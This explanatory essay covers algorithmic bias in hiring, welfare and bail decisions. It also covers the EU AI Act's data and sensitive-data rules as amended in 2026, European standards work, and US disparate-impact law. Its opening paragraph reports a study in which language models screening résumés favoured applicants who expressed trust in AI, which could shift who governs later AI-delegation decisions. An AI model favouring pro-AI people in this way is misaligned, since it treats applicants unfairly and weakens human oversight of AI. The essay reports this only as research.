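*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that language models screening résumés favoured applicants who expressed trust in AI over others with matched qualifications. It also found that such screening can change who sits on decision-making bodies, which can affect later decisions about delegating work to AI. An audit of the model's training data would not reveal this loop, because the change occurs in the organisation's membership.

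### Institutions and the people who make data

Narayanan concludes from results such as Kentucky's that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He therefore argues that reformers should study and redesign the whole institution, including its goals, its staff's discretion and people's chances to appeal.

In hiring, one critic objects that vendors advertise successful bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether their products predict job performance. A tool that gives every group equal results may still put applicants through a test that cannot predict how well they would do the job. In welfare, governments have used automated systems to accuse people of fraud, often on flawed data and with no way to appeal. Spreading false accusations equally among groups would not help the people accused.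 In the Netherlands, a scandal over such accusations led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021.

Narayanan's remedies include explanations, appeals and outreach to groups that rarely apply. He also cites research showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping additional people than by spending the same money on better predictions. These remedies also cost money. Appeals need staff, and saving on staff is a major reason for automating decisions.

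*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) makes a related argument about the organisations that produce datasets. In 2015 Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not "real" and cancelled their accounts. Adding Indigenous names to the training data might have helped, but it would not have settled who decides what a real name is or whether Facebook needed a real-name rule.

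Miceli and colleagues also object to treating the personal opinions of data workers as the main source of biased labels. They interviewed workers in Venezuela and in Argentina, where pay was about $1.80 an hour. These workers label data using categories and instructions from clients, and those on online platforms risk a ban if they do not comply. Checking workers for prejudice will not reveal faults in those instructions. Miceli and colleagues therefore want documentation to record who set the categories and the conditions under which workers applied them.

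This extends data governance to the companies that commission data, but the paper is a commentary and does not measure how much bias comes from instructions and how much from workers. A researcher could measure this by giving randomly chosen workers different instructions for the same records and comparing the variation between instructions with the variation between workers.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to correct

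Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. An employer who turns down a woman can usually offer a plausible reason, and may not know the real one. An algorithm has a stated objective, a list of features and a set of training data. An investigator can change one detail of an application and run the algorithm again. This works only if organisations keep the necessary records and investigators can access them.

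Cases described earlier support part of this argument. Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain the health tool on a different label and measure the difference, and Amsterdam's pilot produced evidence of its caseworkers' biases as well as the model's. Narayanan accepts that bias is easier to measure in centralised automated systems than in scattered human decisions.

He also cites Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, who simulated bail decisions. They found that using an algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. A real court might not achieve these gains. Kentucky's judges, for example, followed only some of the recommendations.

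The two sides disagree most about how much correcting an algorithm changes final decisions. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people given neutral recommendations chose both groups about equally often, which supports Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein. Albright's results support Narayanan, because giving defendants with the same score the same recommendation widened the gap between black and white defendants.

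A trial could test this by randomly assigning courts to use either the existing score or a corrected one, and either to keep their procedures or to add quick appeals and written reasons for every override. Researchers would then compare how many days people in each group spent in jail. If the corrected score narrowed the gap between groups under the old procedures, correcting algorithms would be worthwhile even without wider reform. If the gap narrowed only in courts with new procedures, Narayanan would be right to start with the institution.

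The claim about detection needs a separate test. Researchers could give investigators case files from human decision-makers and complete records of algorithms, some with known discrimination and some without, and count how often the investigators correctly identified whether discrimination had occurred.

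## What the law asks of data and what it asks beyond data

The EU AI Act contains unusually detailed rules on data. It will require many of the records that investigators need to test *high-risk* systems for discrimination. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare and policing (listed in Annex III), and AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company or authority that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

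The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Commission proposed this law in November 2025, Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with every change marked. The core data rules, in Article 10, stayed almost the same. The main change concerns the use of sensitive data to look for bias.

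### What Article 10 covers

Article 10 applies to the data a provider uses to train, tune and test a model. Paragraph 2 lists what data governance must cover, and paragraphs 3 and 4 set standards for the data.

| Provision | Subject | Bias it could help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | Relevant design choices | A poor choice of label, such as cost for a tool that ranks patients by need |
| 10(2)(b) | How the data were collected, and their origin | Records that reflect where police patrolled, or text from a model with a hidden trait |
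| 10(2)(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | A word filter that removes pages in African American English |
| 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | A recruiter's rating that stands in for ability |
| 10(2)(e) and (h) | Whether there are enough suitable data, and how to fill gaps | Face analysis trained on few darker-skinned women |
| 10(2)(f) and (g) | Examination for possible biases, and measures against them | Accurate pay records that contain a gender gap |
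| 10(3) | Relevant, representative, correct and complete data | A sample that leaves people out |
| 10(4) | The setting in which people will use the system | A tool tested only on head-office applicants |

The clauses work best together. If the American health tool had fallen under these rules, clause (d) would have required its developers to state their assumption that cost represented need, and clause (f) would have required them to check whether that assumption was likely to affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination.

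Clause (f) emphasizes cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A company that trains a patrol-planning system on crime records would therefore have to consider whether earlier patrols had affected those records.

Article 10 lists "relevant design choices" among its practices for datasets, so the phrase most naturally means choices about data, such as which outcome to record. Taken alone, it could cover almost anything a developer decides, but in this context it is a weak basis for regulating a loss function or the threshold for refusing a loan. For systems that do not involve training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data.

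### Representative data and unfair pay

Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the deployer will use the system. A provider can meet these requirements by combining datasets, such as adding a second collection of photographs to one that contains few women.

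The qualifications make the standard achievable. They also let a provider depart from exact proportions when this improves the system. For example, Bell and Sagun narrowed gaps in age recognition by adding photographs of faces labelled black.

A dataset can meet the standard and still record an injustice. A provider that checked only for compliance with paragraph 3 could approve the accountants' pay records for a tool that suggests salaries, because the records are complete and correct, even though they show a pay gap between men and women.

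Clause (f) of paragraph 2 should prevent this, because EU law prohibits unequal pay for equal work. Clause (g) then requires "appropriate measures" but does not name any. The provider might replace the recorded salaries with fairer ones and argue that past underpayment counts as an error in data meant for setting fair salaries. That is a reasonable interpretation of "in view of the intended purpose", but the Act does not specify what the new figures should be.

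### Sensitive data and the search for bias

A provider needs to know some applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from ethnic minorities more often than others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from processing *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

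Estimating ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods, as researchers did for American taxpayers, may not avoid the legal restrictions on sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these restrictions can also cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

Article 10(5) of the original Act created an exception that only providers of high-risk systems could use. *Recital 70*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, justified the exception as a matter of "substantial public interest", which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits the use of special categories of data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examined the exception alongside the new duty to look for bias in datasets.

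The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* gives the text. Processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply in addition to ordinary data protection law:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
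2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can use the data. The organisation documents their access, and they have a duty of confidentiality.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
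6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these safeguards make it harder to check a correction. The ban on access by other parties could prevent a company from giving the data to an independent auditor, who might then have to rely on the company's own calculations. The deletion rule is a problem if bias reappears, as in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. A provider that had deleted its sensitive data after the first test would have to collect more and justify its use again.

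Paragraph 2 of Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that bought a screening tool can now use the exception to test the tool on its own applicants, and a chatbot developer can use the exception too. They may use it only for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and all six conditions apply.

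The paragraph also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems still have that duty under Article 10, but the employer and the chatbot developer may decide not to look. A company that fears lawsuits might prefer not to produce evidence against itself.

Data protection authorities worried that the exception would become too broad. The Commission's proposal had lowered the requirement from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to restore the stricter wording and to limit the extension to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The final text restored "strictly necessary" and listed the kinds of harm that qualify, but it set no minimum level of seriousness. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) still listed the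 processing of sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards.

Access to sensitive data also does not guarantee a fair system. According to an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, data on ethnicity may be necessary to build a non-discriminatory system but is not sufficient.

### Duties that do not depend on the dataset

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider first has to reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These duties cover choices that Article 10 barely addresses. If compressing a hiring model made it less accurate for women, the provider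 would have to deal with that risk even if the training data were flawless.

The provider also has to test the system before selling it, against measures and limits set in advance, so it cannot wait for the results and then pick a fairness measure that the system passes. But Article 9 does not specify which fairness measure to use, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates. It also does not define how much remaining risk is "acceptable". The article applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it would not cover the way elections influence judges.

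Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

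Kentucky's bail decisions and Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment suggest that neither the power to override advice nor doubts about its quality will reliably prevent unfair decisions.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. This rule may not cover a system that stays fixed until its provider releases a retrained version, but Article 10's requirement to examine training data would still apply to the new version.

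Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign supervision to people with enough training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must tell those people.

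Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who could be affected, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and how people can complain. This requirement comes closest to Narayanan's proposal to examine the whole institution, but it applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a résumé screener doesn't have to make this assessment. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

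### Later deadlines

Few of these duties apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by existing safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III systems already on the market by their deadline must comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must do so by 2 August 2030.

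A company could therefore launch a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 10, provided it doesn't substantially change the tool. Discrimination law would still apply to the employers.

### Standards that are not ready

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Providers do not have to follow such standards, but they have a strong incentive to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not comply.

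Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing one standard on datasets, prEN 18284, and another on managing bias, prEN 18283. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the first will define ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The second will cover bias from "algorithm design choices" as well as bias in data, so the drafters do not treat bias purely as a data problem.

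But the bias standard covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, judged by their own specification of the system. It could therefore miss bias that comes from the specification itself, as when a buyer orders a health tool to predict cost and the tool does exactly that.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced measures to finish the key standards by the last quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to complete six of the most delayed drafts. The drafters then aimed to submit both texts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before public consultation.

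In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, still listed the bias and datasets standards as under development. It listed a related standard on quality management as published, although its draft had failed the first vote and attracted 1,288 comments. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. In August, DIN's page for the datasets standard listed no draft. Neither standard is therefore likely to be final by the end of the year.

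James Davenport, who leads the group drafting both, described some of the difficulties in his June 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). He gave two reasons for not yet standardising the exception for sensitive data. The exception is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and the committee had little earlier work or specific expertise to draw on. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". Whether synthetic data can replace real data, for example, depends on the system and the bias. In his outline of the bias standard, he also asked for help with the section on measures of bias.

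*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) argues that a standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the range of AI systems, because experts disagree about what bias is and what counts as unfair varies with a system's use. Davis and Schmidt also question whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to settle moral questions that lawmakers left open. If the committee waits for interested parties to agree, it may never finish. In January 2025 the Commission told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. That expertise may improve the drafts, but it cannot produce agreement on which fairness measure to use.

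### American law on unequal effects

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 10. It comes closest to regulating biased algorithms through claims of disparate impact, which challenge neutral-looking practices that harm some groups more than others. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about diploma and test requirements that excluded black workers, and Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. The EU already prohibited this kind of harm as *indirect discrimination*, and the AI Act adds duties to prevent it.

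A disparate impact case starts from results, so applicants do not have to show that the training data were defective. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. If a hiring model selects 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 43% of the men's, below the 80% threshold. The employer can still defend the model as necessary for the job.

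In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order's stated reason was that the rule pushes employers to consider race to avoid liability. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so people can still bring their own suits against employers, but with much less help from the government.

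The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about discrimination at work, decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on fair lending. In December the Justice Department deleted it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

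Private cases have continued. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, which alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people. The judge did not decide whether the allegation is true.

Some states have strengthened their own rules. California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of testing, relevant in court. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. These rules may face challenges too, since another executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws.
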